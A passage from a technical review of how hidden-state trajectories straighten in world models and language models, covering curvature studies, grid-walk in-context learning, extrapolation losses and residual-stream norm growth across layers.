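The pattern reversed in DINO-WM, a world model built on DINOv2. As the weight rose from 0 to 0.1, success on PushT increased from 42% to 66%, while success on OGBench-Cube fell from 86% to 74%. These figures are uncertain because each setting had only one training run and 50 attempts. Still, together with the LeWorldModel results, they suggest that straightening affects planning, and that whether it helps or hurts depends on both the task and the model. Its effect on prediction seems to vary too, since Harrington and colleagues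 found that a curvature penalty made a video network's predictions worse.

### More specific objectives

PushT shows a weakness in the argument for straight paths. Even in Wang and colleagues' simplified model, where each action adds its effect, the path is straight only while the actions point the same way. If a robot changes direction, its path should bend, and a loss that penalizes every bend favors an encoder that obscures the action's effect.

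Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, therefore trained LeWorldModel so that the angle between two steps would match the angle between the corresponding actions. On the same four tasks, with five planners each, matching angles beat ordinary straightening in 16 of the 20 combinations, tied in two and lost in two, although many differences were small compared with the variation between runs. On PushT, one of the planners succeeded in 64% of attempts with the original model, 65% with ordinary straightening and 77% with matched angles. The advantage was less clear on Reacher, where the same action moves the arm's tip differently depending on the position of its joints.

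Networks can also be trained on distance directly. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked whether pairs of images that were further apart in the task, for example in the block's position and angle, were also further apart in each model's representation. The rank correlation for LeWorldModel was only 0.13 on PushT and 0.00 on OGBench-Cube, compared with 0.70 and 0.46 for DINO-WM. LeWorldModel's relatively straight paths had not given it meaningful distances between arbitrary states. A straightness loss compares only neighboring steps on the same path, so it doesn't directly constrain how far apart two different paths are.

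When Hu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel to make the two kinds of distance agree, its average success rate rose on all five of their tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points with one of the planners. Unlike straightening, the method requires measurements of the true physical state during training. Agreement over all pairs of images also can't fully explain success, because the original LeWorldModel solved 96% of PushT problems in its own paper despite the correlation of 0.13.

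## How token trajectories straighten in language models

Sequence trajectories in language models become less curved, although the models are trained to predict the next token and that objective does not reward straight paths. Hosseini and Fedorenko showed this by running 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words, from books, newspapers and websites, through GPT-2 XL and measuring each sentence's curvature at every layer.

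### A drop of about ten degrees

At the first layer, the sentences' trajectories turned by about 120 degrees on average, the same as random paths of matching length. Curvature then fell gradually to about 110 degrees in the middle of the network. The middle layers reduced curvature in every sentence, though by different amounts.

An untrained copy of GPT-2 XL showed no systematic change in curvature from layer to layer. The trained and untrained networks differed clearly even when the researchers compared only the 300 sentences with the largest drop in curvature in each. The drop also appeared with a second collection of texts and in three other trained models: the transformers Pythia-1.4B and OPT-1.3B, and the recurrent network RWKV.

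These paths are less jagged than at the input, but they are far from straight. At 110 degrees, each step still points partly backwards relative to the previous one. If the steps are equal in length, linear extrapolation has a 64% larger error than predicting no change. At 120 degrees, its error is 73% larger. The paths could still be straight enough to extrapolate along some directions in the 1,600-dimensional space, but an angle measured in the full space would not show this.

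Slow change alone could produce a drop of this size. If each state keeps a fixed fraction of the previous one and adds fresh noise, the path turns by 110 degrees when that fraction is just under a third. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in simulations that this relation does not depend on the number of dimensions (*Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing*).

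### Prediction or learned averaging

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) measured straightening in Gemma-2-27B on 600 story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage. Straightening peaked between layers 15 and 25 of the model's 46 layers, and it was weaker when the researchers shuffled each passage's tokens. Word choice alone therefore can't explain the effect, and the results from the untrained GPT-2 XL show that the architecture alone can't either.

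Like other untrained controls, this one doesn't rule out learned averaging. Shuffling doesn't either, because a shuffled passage offers few tokens that belong together.

Hosseini and Fedorenko's supplementary experiments provide some hints about why paths straighten. They disabled single components of GPT-2 XL at five different depths, and curvature fell least when they disabled attention in an early layer. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so averaging and any circuit that extrapolates would both depend on it. Paths also straightened in RWKV, which carries forward a decaying average of earlier tokens instead of using this kind of attention.

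The results for BERT complicate the prediction account because they show that straightening does not require training on next-word prediction. BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, yet its curvature also fell in the later layers.

As a better test, Hosseini and Fedorenko propose training models on artificial texts that differ in how far back the useful context reaches. If paths straightened even where only the last few tokens mattered, slowly changing context could not be the cause.

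### Model size and training data

Larger models straighten token trajectories more. Across five GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the largest drop in curvature within a model grew roughly with the logarithm of model size. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) found lower curvature in larger Pythia models, across sizes from 14 million to 1 billion parameters.

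To vary the amount of training data separately, Hosseini and Fedorenko trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The model trained on 1 million words hardly differed from an untrained one. The drop in curvature was larger with 10 million words and larger again with 100 million, and the layer with the largest drop moved deeper into the network. The drop did not grow further with 1 billion words.

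That plateau depends on the reference point, because the researchers measured the drop in curvature from each model's own first layer. The curvature itself was still lower at 1 billion words than at 100 million. The first layer must therefore have become straighter too, which hid the improvement in the deeper layers.

Saved copies of models from different stages of training show when straightening begins. King and colleagues found that curvature in Pythia-2.8B fell markedly about 0.7% of the way through training, or about 2 billion tokens. Skean and colleagues found that the early layers of Pythia-410M soon stopped changing much, while trajectories in the middle layers kept getting straighter.

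Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that larger models predict words better because their paths are straighter. Comparing models of different sizes can't test this, because a larger model also has more layers, more dimensions and more stored knowledge. Any of these could improve prediction and lower curvature without the lower curvature causing the better prediction.

Skean and colleagues provide evidence that looks more direct but has two limitations. They used the states of each layer of Pythia-410M as features for 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic or finding duplicate questions. Layers with lower curvature tended to score better. But neighboring layers resemble each other, and the scores tend to peak in the middle of the network, so any quantity with a peak or a dip there would correlate with them. The result also concerns which layer provides the best features, so it doesn't show that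 the model is more often right about texts whose paths are straighter.

### Why the paths bend again near the output

After the middle of GPT-2 XL, curvature stayed roughly level in some sentences and rose back towards its starting value in others. Trajectories in Gemma-2-27B also became somewhat less straight in the last layers. The usual explanation is that a model eventually has to turn its states back into words.

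After "The quick brown", the last layer has to give "fox" a higher score than every other token, and after "fox" it has to do the same for "jumps". The vectors for these words are largely unrelated, as they were at the input, so states that move close to each in turn will trace a jagged path again. The middle layers can instead represent what neighboring positions have in common, such as the topic or type of sentence.

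If this is right, the straightest layers are not the ones that determine the next word. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that tasks needing a general representation of a text work best with intermediate layers, while generating text benefits from the full depth of the network.

Their study also suggests that some of the straightening may be an artifact. In the middle layers of models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters, the state of the first token became extremely large. The step from a huge first state to an ordinary second one runs almost entirely along the first state's direction, so it is probably close to perpendicular to the next step. The first turn would then measure about 90 degrees instead of 120. A sentence of 12 tokens has ten turns, so this change would lower its average curvature by 3 degrees.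 If the first state returned to a normal size in the last layers, the average would rise again.

Nobody seems to have checked how much this contributes to the drop of 10 degrees in GPT-2 XL. It is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because King and colleagues left out the opening tokens and still found that curvature in the same model fell to a minimum near layer 23 of 48. It also can't easily explain the difference between natural and shuffled passages, since both have a first token.

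### Predictable sentences and model-written text

Curvature also varies between sentences, and Hosseini and Fedorenko tested whether predictable sentences follow straighter paths. They measured predictability by surprisal, the −log₂ of a word's probability given the two words before it. A word that follows its two predecessors one time in eight has a surprisal of 3 bits. They averaged surprisal over each sentence and correlated the average with the sentence's curvature.

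The correlation between surprisal and curvature was near zero in the early layers and peaked at roughly 0.2 around layer 20, so surprisal accounted for only about 4% of the variation in curvature between sentences. The untrained model showed no such relation beyond its first layer. A measure of surprisal based on grammar gave similar results, and both measures correlated with curvature more strongly than word frequency did. The probabilities came from word counts and a grammar model, not from GPT-2 XL, so the experiment links curvature to how predictable the text is in general and not to the model's own predictions.

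The gap in curvature between human-written and model-written continuations fits the same pattern. It was widest around layer 20, and it remained when the model wrote 14 tokens instead of 7, searched for the most probable sequence as a whole, or picked at random from the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

Hosseini and Fedorenko consider this perhaps the most direct test of their hypothesis, because a model that extrapolates along straight lines should generate text with straight paths. But text made of probable tokens also tends to stay on topic and repeat itself. After the prompt "He is a", the human author continued with "young pup and will learn over", while GPT-2 XL continued with "very good player, he is a", repeating the prompt. A model that merely averages recent context would probably also trace a straighter path through such text.

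Neither experiment shows whether curvature is related to accuracy. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is false but contains no surprising sequence of three words, and a model that has learned this common mistake might well write it. To test for a relationship, researchers would have to compare true and false sentences that are equally predictable.

### Random walks on a grid of words

Models can also learn patterns from a prompt without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* tested whether paths become straighter as this happens. The researchers placed 36 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "milk", on a 6 × 6 grid and moved at random between neighboring words. Gemma-2-27B received only the list of visited words and had to infer from it which words were neighbors.

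They then measured the path through five-word test walks that had not appeared in the prompt. Early in the prompt, the model gave similar scores to neighbors and non-neighbors of the current word. Near the end of a 1,024-token prompt, neighbors scored much higher, and the path through the test walk was straighter in layers 15 to 25. The path was no straighter for test walks that had occurred once in the prompt than for new ones, so the effect doesn't depend on recalling whole sequences.

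The study measured both changes at five prompt lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens. Average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the neighbors' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any two quantities that rise steadily over five points will correlate strongly. For example, the numbers 1 to 5 and their squares correlate at 0.98.

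Raw logits are also a poor measure of prediction, because adding the same amount to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The gap between the logits of neighbors and non-neighbors is more informative, and its correlation with straightening was 0.87. The study lacks a control in which the same words appear in random order for 1,024 tokens, so it can't rule out that a longer prompt straightens paths even when there is no grid to learn.

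A harder version of the task hid the grid by using any of four words for each of its 16 places. The researchers also kept certain pairs of words from neighboring places out of the prompt. The model still favored the withheld neighbors, though less strongly than those it had seen, and paths through the withheld pairs were 0.6 standard deviations straighter than early in the prompt. The model must have done more than memorize pairs of words. However, the four words for a place had similar meanings, such as four animals, so the model could have transferred what it learned about one animal to another.

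### How mixing neighbors could straighten the walks

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simple account of what happens in such tasks. The study used Llama-3.1-8B and a 4 × 4 grid. After a long prompt, the average states of the 16 words form a map of the grid, with neighbors close together. The researchers examined two kinds of attention head, the units that carry out attention within a layer:

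- *Previous-token heads* copy information from each token to the next.
- *Induction heads* use this information to find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict what followed them. If "bird" came after "apple" before, they favor "bird" the next time "apple" appears.

The intact model gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. Disabling 32 previous-token heads reduced this to about 0.30 and destroyed the map. Disabling 32 induction heads reduced it to about 0.40 but preserved the map, so the model could predict badly even with an orderly map. Disabling 32 other heads chosen at random had little effect.

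The map may be a by-product of mixing each word's vector with those of its neighbors. The researchers gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbors' vectors, and this step alone recreated the grid.

The angle formula gives the effect of the same mixing step on a walk's curvature, which the study doesn't measure. With purely random vectors, the path turns by 120 degrees at each word. After mixing, it turns by about 102 degrees where the walk goes straight ahead on the grid and 104 where it rounds a corner. These figures assume that the word is away from the edges and the walk doesn't double back. Mixing neighbors can therefore straighten these walks by more than 15 degrees without any extrapolation.

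However, previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, while the map appears only after many tokens. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) may explain the delay. The paper analyzes a simplified transformer in which attention averages over the words that can follow the current one. Early in the prompt, this average depends on the few steps the walk has taken. As the prompt gets longer, the average approaches a fixed value for each word, and further layers make neighbors more alike. The theory assumes the attention patterns instead of deriving them, but Yang and colleagues found that their assumption covers more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

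This kind of averaging is useful because a mixture of a word's neighbors contains the information needed to predict a valid next word. Trajectories could therefore straighten as predictions improve, because both depend on the same averages, even if the model never uses the straightness itself.

A model can also build an accurate map of the grid and fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on similar walks. The models usually named a valid next word when they continued the walk directly. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer, although their states mapped the grid just as well.

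In a second task, the models saw several examples of a rule, such as "go two places down the grid", and had to apply it to a new word. The best accuracy was about 40%, on the smaller grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so understanding the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues measured distances between words, not the curvature of paths, but their result gives reason not to infer ability from orderly geometry of either kind.

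### Few-shot tasks and riddles

Gemma-2-27B's paths followed a different pattern when the prompt consisted of separate questions and answers, as in few-shot tasks, where several solved examples precede a new question. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* used eight examples such as "Q: Latvia", "A: Riga" and measured straightening separately for the question, the fixed formatting before the answer, and the answer itself. For riddles with five answer options, it compared prompts with and without eight solved riddles. The table shows how straightness changed and gives the differences in standard deviations where the study reports them.

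| Part of the prompt | Countries and capitals, as examples accumulate | Riddles, with eight examples instead of none |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Fell by 2.18 after the first example, then stayed level | Fell by 0.18, within chance |
| Formatting or answer options | Rose steadily | Rose by 1.8 |
| Answer | No significant change | Fell by 1.0 |

The paths straightened where the text followed a repeated template. At the answer, where the model must apply what it learned from the examples, they stayed the same or became more curved. Two other tasks, counting the color words in a list that also contains animals and finding the position of a fruit among animals, gave similar results. When the task was to choose the last of five items, straightness at the formatting and at the answer shifted one way and then recovered.

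The researchers conclude that models have several strategies for learning from a prompt and that only some of them produce straight paths. They interpret the sharp fall in curvature after the first question as a sign that the model has recognized the format and no longer treats the question as a continuation of the text. The fall could also come from an unusually large first state. If the measurement includes the start of the prompt, this state would make one of the first question's few turns close to 90 degrees, and later questions would have no such turn. The effect would be much weaker in riddles because their questions are longer, and the fall there was small.

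The results are evidence against using straightness as a general measure of in-context learning. They are weaker evidence about whether a straighter path makes an answer more likely to be correct, because the few-shot analysis included only prompts that the model answered correctly. Curvature is also hard to measure for short answers. A turn requires three successive states, so the turns at a one-token answer must include neighboring tokens, some of which may belong to the template. A direct test would compare right and wrong answers of the same length to the same kind of question.

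## Whether language models use the straight path to predict

Token trajectories straighten in the middle layers of language models, but this can help prediction only if the later layers use it. King and colleagues tested whether they do in three experiments, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They first checked whether models are less certain after a bend in the path, then bent paths artificially, and finally trained models to have straighter or more curved paths.

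### Uncertainty after a bend

For each token, King and colleagues averaged the last three angles of the path, which span five tokens, and compared this average with the entropy of the model's next prediction. They ran GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B on short sentences and on story passages whose last word people can guess only from the whole passage. In the middle layers, entropy tended to be higher after a more curved path. This relation was strongest near the layers where paths are straightest, and averaging more than three angles did not strengthen it.

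The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so curvature accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in entropy. If entropy has a standard deviation of 2 bits across tokens, a prediction based on curvature will still typically be off by 1.98 bits. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the token with the more curved path will have the higher entropy in about 55% of random pairs. The researchers point out that a single number can't summarize a state with thousands of dimensions, which is a fair defense of curvature as a clue to how models work. But curvature has little use as a gauge of uncertainty, because anyone who can read the states can also get the entropy directly from the output.

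The team also tried predicting uncertainty from the norm of the recent states and from the distance between them. At the straightest layers, both did worse than curvature. To control for word frequency, they compared a regression on frequency alone with one that also included curvature. They show the difference only in a plot, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.15 remains. They didn't control for the surprisal of the recent words. An odd passage could bend the path and make the next word hard to guess without either effect causing the other.

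The link between curvature and entropy developed during training. In Pythia-2.8B it was weak after 0.07% of training and much stronger after 0.7%, by which point the paths had also straightened. But there were no checkpoints in between, and the model trained on almost 2 billion tokens in that interval, so it must have learned a great deal else too.

### Five ways to push a state

To test whether curvature affects entropy, King and colleagues changed the curvature while keeping the text the same. They took one token's state at a middle layer, added a vector 20% as long as the path's next step, and let the model compute the rest. They repeated this 300 times per token with different vectors and checked whether the pushes that increased curvature also increased entropy. Five versions of the experiment restricted the direction of the push in different ways:

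- *Full space*: any direction.
- *Random subspace*: directions within a randomly chosen plane.
- *Activation subspace*: the plane in which the states of the whole dataset vary most.
- *Trajectory subspace*: the plane in which the steps of this particular text vary most.
- *Planar subspace*: the plane that contains the last two steps of the path.

In the first three versions, changes in curvature were not reliably related to changes in entropy. The two rose and fell together in the trajectory subspace, and did so most strongly in the planar subspace. The researchers conclude that predictions depend on bends along the model's own path and are robust to other bends.

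Geometry alone could produce much of this contrast. The angle between the last two steps changes much only when the state moves within their plane. In GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, a random push moves the state in any given direction by only about a fortieth of the push's length. If the steps are equally long, such a push changes the angle by a few tenths of a degree, compared with up to 11.5 degrees for a push within the plane. Nearly all of a random push goes in directions unrelated to the bend, and their effects on entropy far outweigh any effect of the bend. If the plane has no special importance for the output, a correlation of 0.3 for planar pushes would shrink to about 0.01 for random ones. The team reweighted the pushes so that all five versions changed curvature by similar amounts, but this doesn't remove the unrelated movement.

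The null results for unaligned pushes are therefore weak evidence that other changes don't matter. The positive result is more informative because geometry doesn't determine its sign. In the late layers of Pythia, the planar correlation was negative. Pushes in the middle layers left the model's ranking of possible next tokens largely intact, but pushes in the late layers scrambled it, so the researchers treat the reversal as a sign of general disruption.

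### What else an aligned push changes

Even the aligned pushes don't change curvature alone. Suppose the last two steps are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the path turns 90 degrees. Moving the final state by 0.2 in the direction of the first step reduces the turn to 79 degrees. Moving it by 0.2 in the direction of the second step leaves the angle at 90 degrees but makes that step 20% longer. Most pushes within the plane of the two steps change both the angle and the step length, and usually the norm of the state as well.

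Straightening the path also changes the state's content, because it moves the current state in the direction of the earlier step, which is the difference between two other tokens' states. At "brown" in "The quick brown fox", the push adds a little of the state for "quick" and subtracts a little of the state for "The". The model might become more certain because of this mixture, not because of the smaller angle. The activation subspace doesn't control for this, because its directions come from the whole dataset and not from the neighboring tokens.

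A better test would rotate the last step without changing its length, and would also bend the path by moving an earlier state instead of the current one. If later layers respond to the bend itself, entropy should rise whichever state is moved. Measuring the size of the effect in bits would also help, since a correlation shows only how consistently two quantities change together.

### Training for straighter sentences

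In the third experiment, King and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on 100 million tokens from books and Wikipedia. One version had a term in its loss that penalized the average angle at layers 7 and 8, a second had the same term with its sign reversed, which rewarded curvature, and a third had no such term. The weight of the term rose gradually from 0 to 0.01. The team trained each version three times with different random seeds. They chose the middle layers partly because a penalty at other layers consistently raised the validation loss.

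The penalty straightened the paths as intended. Models trained with it had slightly lower entropy than the ordinary models on all three test collections, and the reversed penalty raised entropy on two of the three. Validation loss was similar in all versions. Because the experiment changed the training directly, it is better evidence than the correlation that straightening affects entropy, though the penalty may have altered more than the angles.

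The comparison covers only sentences that became straighter under the penalty and more curved under its reversal, which could exaggerate the effect. Suppose two ordinary models differ only in their random seed, and we select the sentences for which the first has straighter paths. If curvature and entropy are related at all, the first model will probably also have lower entropy on those sentences, although nobody trained it to. Averaging over all sentences would avoid this problem.

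The penalty experiment is also limited to GPT-2 models with 768 dimensions, and larger models might respond differently. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* examined whether the distances between states reflect what matters for the output. In Pythia models with up to 1,024 dimensions, the late layers gradually lost this property during training even as the loss kept improving, while models with 2,048 or more dimensions kept it.

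### Why lower entropy is not better calibration

A model can become more confident without becoming more accurate or changing its average loss. Suppose the next token is "fox" 80% of the time, and the model must divide its probability between "fox" and one alternative.

| Probability given to "fox" | Entropy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
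| 88% | 0.53 bits | 0.76 bits |

Raising the predicted probability from 70% to 88% lowers the entropy by 0.35 bits without changing the loss, but only replaces underconfidence with overconfidence. Entropy equals loss when the probability is right. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) applies the same standard to whole texts, calling a model calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates matches its loss on human text. Base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, mostly had too much entropy, and the gap grew as they wrote more. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little. Lowering entropy could therefore improve one model and harm another.

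King and colleagues leave open whether their penalty improves calibration. As an easy first check, they could compare each model's average entropy with its average loss on the same human text. A growing gap would suggest that calibration is worsening, but equal averages would not show that a model is well calibrated, because overconfidence on some tokens can offset underconfidence on others.

### A trajectory the model may not use

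King and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models predict by extrapolation. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, a study from June 2026, concludes instead that the trajectory is "in the representation, not in the processing strategy". It argues that people plan what they say or write a few words at a time, so text keeps heading in one direction for short stretches. On this view, a model trained on such text would have states that reflect this continuity even if it computed every prediction from scratch using the full context.

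The main evidence is that the path hardly keeps its direction. At layer 6 of a 12-layer GPT-2, the absolute cosine between a line fitted to three words and a later step was only 0.10 for the first step that shares no state with the line, and 0.08 for the next two. Even these small values may not reflect momentum, because unrelated steps spread over about 64 dimensions would also give 0.10.

The study calls layer 6 "the predictive layer", apparently because it used that layer to predict how long people take to read each word. The model's own predictions come from the last layer, where the cosine did not fade, possibly because of a few large coordinates. The middle of the network is still worth examining because King and colleagues suspect that extrapolation happens there.

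Another result from the study is harder to reconcile with extrapolation. If a model extended the line and converted the predicted state into a word, words whose states land far from the line should have high surprisal, meaning the model gave them low probability. The correlation between that distance and surprisal was only 0.044, and it was nearly the same in two Pythia models. Words like "and" and "that" were often easy to predict but far from the line, probably because they open a new clause, while words like "ocean" could be hard to predict but close to it. However, the distance is measured across all 768 dimensions, so it could miss extrapolation that happens in only a few of them.

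People read words far from the line more slowly, by about 0.8% when the words were unsurprising. Surprising words close to the line slowed readers by about 4%. People may therefore follow the direction of a text even if language models do not.

### Predictable and novel parts of a state

The full state may be the wrong thing to measure if only part of it is predictable. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a tool that splits each state of Gemma-2-2B into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a novel remainder. The predictable part changed slowly and followed the events of a story, while the remainder followed individual words.

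In conversations, the predictable part traced a much smoother path than the novel part. Its tortuosity, a measure of how much a curve winds, was about 2, compared with 25 to 30. Lubana and colleagues relate this to temporal straightening, but much of the smoothness comes from the tool, which builds the predictable part as a weighted average of earlier tokens. They also measured tortuosity in a two-dimensional UMAP map, which keeps similar points close together but can distort distances and angles.

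The weights in that average are never negative, so the result always lies among the earlier tokens' representations. Linear extrapolation goes beyond them, since 2 × current − previous gives the previous state a weight of −1. The tool also uses the current state to choose which earlier tokens to average, so the "predictable" part is not a pure forecast. The tool's success shows that much of a state can be rebuilt from context, which fits the averaging explanation at least as well as the extrapolation one.

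Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable part of the model's state can affect the output. In random walks on a grid of nine words, they replaced the final state's position in a two-dimensional map with that of another word. For four of the nine words, the model's predictions shifted to the new word's neighbors as expected, and no other part of the state allowed such edits. King and colleagues see a parallel with their own pushes. However, the edit changes the model's representation of where it is on the grid, and doesn't specifically test the angle of the path.

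### Semantic Tube Prediction

If models don't extrapolate on their own, straighter paths might still help them learn. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, propose that error-free text follows a nearly straight path and that sideways deviations are noise. During fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, they pick three positions s < r < t at random and add a small multiple of this loss:

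1 − cos(angle between x(r) − x(s) and x(t) − x(r))

It resembles the straightness loss for images, except that the three states can be far apart in the text.

The main test was turning English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Llama 3 models trained with the added loss on a sixteenth of the data did as well as models fine-tuned the ordinary way on all of it. They were trained for 16 times as many passes over the smaller set, so the method saved data but not computation. Repeating the data that often can cause overfitting, and the comparison doesn't show whether a conventional remedy for overfitting would have worked as well.

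The measured angles support the hypothesis less well than the accuracy results do. In the model trained without the added loss, the value of that loss was about 1.4 at the last layer, which corresponds to an angle of 114 degrees. Huang and colleagues compare this to Brownian motion, but a random walk would give 1.0 and unrelated points 1.5. Adding the loss with a weight of 0.08 reduced the value to 0.6, or 66 degrees, yet accuracy was highest at a weight of 0.02. A penalty on the angles between neighboring steps, much like the one King and colleagues used, gave the lowest accuracy of the four types of loss that Huang and colleagues compared. Agreement in direction over longer stretches may therefore matter more than smoothness from token to token. *ControlJEPA* (2026) adds that angle penalties limit only the direction of movement, so a path can still drift far from its intended course.

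Yuan (2026), in *Semantic Step Prediction*, tested extrapolation by placing a marker between the steps of written math solutions, extending the line through the model's states at two successive markers, and comparing the result with its state at the third. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the squared error was 0.955 times the squared length of the true state. Predicting that the third state would equal the second would have given roughly 0.38, if the steps were about equally long. The extrapolated state gave the same most probable token as the true state only 19.1% of the time. The test was harsh because the markers were far apart and the model had not been trained to use them.

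Yuan then fine-tuned the model in several ways and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Training | Relative squared error of extrapolation | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.955 | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.600 | 73.0% |
| With the added loss at random tokens | 0.226 | 66.9% |
| With the added loss at successive markers | 0.006 | 73.0% |

The poor result for random tokens conflicts with the gains that Huang and colleagues report on the same benchmark with other models. The weight of the loss may explain the difference, since Yuan set it to 1 in the combined objective, while Huang and colleagues usually got the best results with weights between 0.01 and 0.08.

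Applying the loss at successive markers made extrapolation 100 times more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning did, and the most probable token matched 93.4% of the time. But the model solved 963 of the 1,319 problems, as many as the model with ordinary fine-tuning. The loss straightened only the path through the markers, so prediction within each step may have worked as before. Still, we would expect at least some improvement if the model had been able to use the straight path from one reasoning step to the next.

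## How residual connections and growing norms shape paths through the layers

A layer trajectory is the path of one token's state through a network's layers. Its shape depends partly on the architecture, because each layer of a transformer adds to the state it receives instead of replacing it. This makes neighboring states similar and usually gives late states much larger norms than early ones, whatever the layers have learned. Researchers can mistake both effects for signs of orderly computation.

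### Adding instead of replacing

The update from one layer to the next is

next state = current state + layer output

A *residual connection*, or skip connection, carries the old state forward unchanged. Each layer adds its output to this running sum, called the residual stream, and each output is one step of the trajectory.

A residual connection alone lowers the turning angle expected by chance from about 120 degrees to about 90, because unrelated layer outputs become the steps of the path, as in a random walk, instead of its points. A turn of 90 degrees is therefore not evidence of learning.

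Addition also lengthens the state. By Pythagoras' theorem, a state of length 3 that gains a perpendicular vector of length 1 grows to √10, or about 3.16. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) derives the general rule that if L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the squared length of the sum is L on average, so its length is about √L. After 48 layers, the length is about 6.9. To overwrite the state, a layer has to add a vector about as long as the state, so the 49th layer would need an output almost seven times as long as the first layer's.

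If later layers write longer vectors, the state grows faster. Suppose each layer writes a perpendicular vector 30% as long as the current state. The state turns by about 17 degrees and becomes 4.4% longer at every layer, so it grows by a factor of about 8 over 48 layers. This growth is exponential because each output is proportional to the state's length, whereas outputs of constant size give square-root growth.

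In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) add that because each layer takes the stream as its input, its output often points partly in the same direction as the stream, especially early in training. Such outputs lengthen the state more than perpendicular ones do. In their experiments, the states of standard transformers became up to 120 times as long as those of a version that controls the length.

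### Is growth a flaw?

Most current language models normalize the input to each layer but not the residual stream itself, a design known as Pre-LN. A layer's output then hardly depends on the stream's norm, but the same output changes the stream's direction much less when that norm is large. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of late layers to this design. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the variance of the stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. At the exponential upper bound, late layers pass on their input almost unchanged.

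They tested this by removing one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models. Removing a late layer usually made little difference to the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In BERT-Large, which normalizes the stream after each addition, removing late layers did the most damage. Two small models that differed only in where they normalized showed the same contrast. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among models of equal width, the deeper ones ended with a higher variance and had less effective layers.

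A layer that hardly turns the state can still matter for the output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran ten math problems through Llama 3.1 70B. From around the middle of the network until the last few layers, the layer outputs were much shorter relative to the residual stream than they had been earlier. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it changed the model's final probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the next token. The change in probabilities is compatible with the MMLU result, because probabilities can shift without changing which answer scores highest.

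Norm growth doesn't fully explain the weakness of late layers. Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, slows the growth by dividing each layer's normalized input by the square root of the layer's number. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studies models that start shallow and gain layers during training. These models relied more on their late layers than ordinary models did, even when both used LayerNorm Scaling, so the order in which layers are trained also matters.

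Other remedies control the state's length more directly. Franke and colleagues multiply the state by fixed factors that keep its length roughly constant, and their models needed up to 40% less training to reach the same loss as a standard design. Figliolia and Millidge store the length separately and remove the part of each layer's output that is parallel to the state, so every layer mainly rotates the state. Their models' advantage over standard transformers increased with depth.

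Srivastava and Kanan argued in *LayerRoPE* (October 2026) that growth isn't a flaw. They examined the weights that rescale each layer's normalized input in 16 language models. In LLaMA-2 7B, about 99% of these weights followed the same rising pattern from layer to layer, while a few outliers changed the direction of the whole set. They interpret this as a code for depth, comparable to how transformers encode a token's position in a text. Their method builds in this code by sharing one set of weights across all layers, then scaling and rotating it according to the layer's number.

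Models with LayerRoPE had the lowest loss of five designs at every size from 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In a separate test, their loss fell almost without interruption as the researchers added layers, up to 512. But LayerRoPE makes the residual stream larger. At 1.3 billion parameters, the stream's variance was 4 to 100 times as high as in the same model without LayerRoPE.

This is good evidence that a large norm isn't harmful in itself. It is weaker evidence that ordinary models use norm growth to encode depth, since each layer already has its own weights and doesn't need a signal marking its position. Franke and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the rising weights. Training penalizes large weights in the main part of a layer, so the model probably uses the rescaling weights to increase the norm of the layer's output. Methods that suppress norm growth and a method that increases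 it both outperform the standard design, so the norm of a state is a poor guide to the quality of the computation.

### What growth does to each measure

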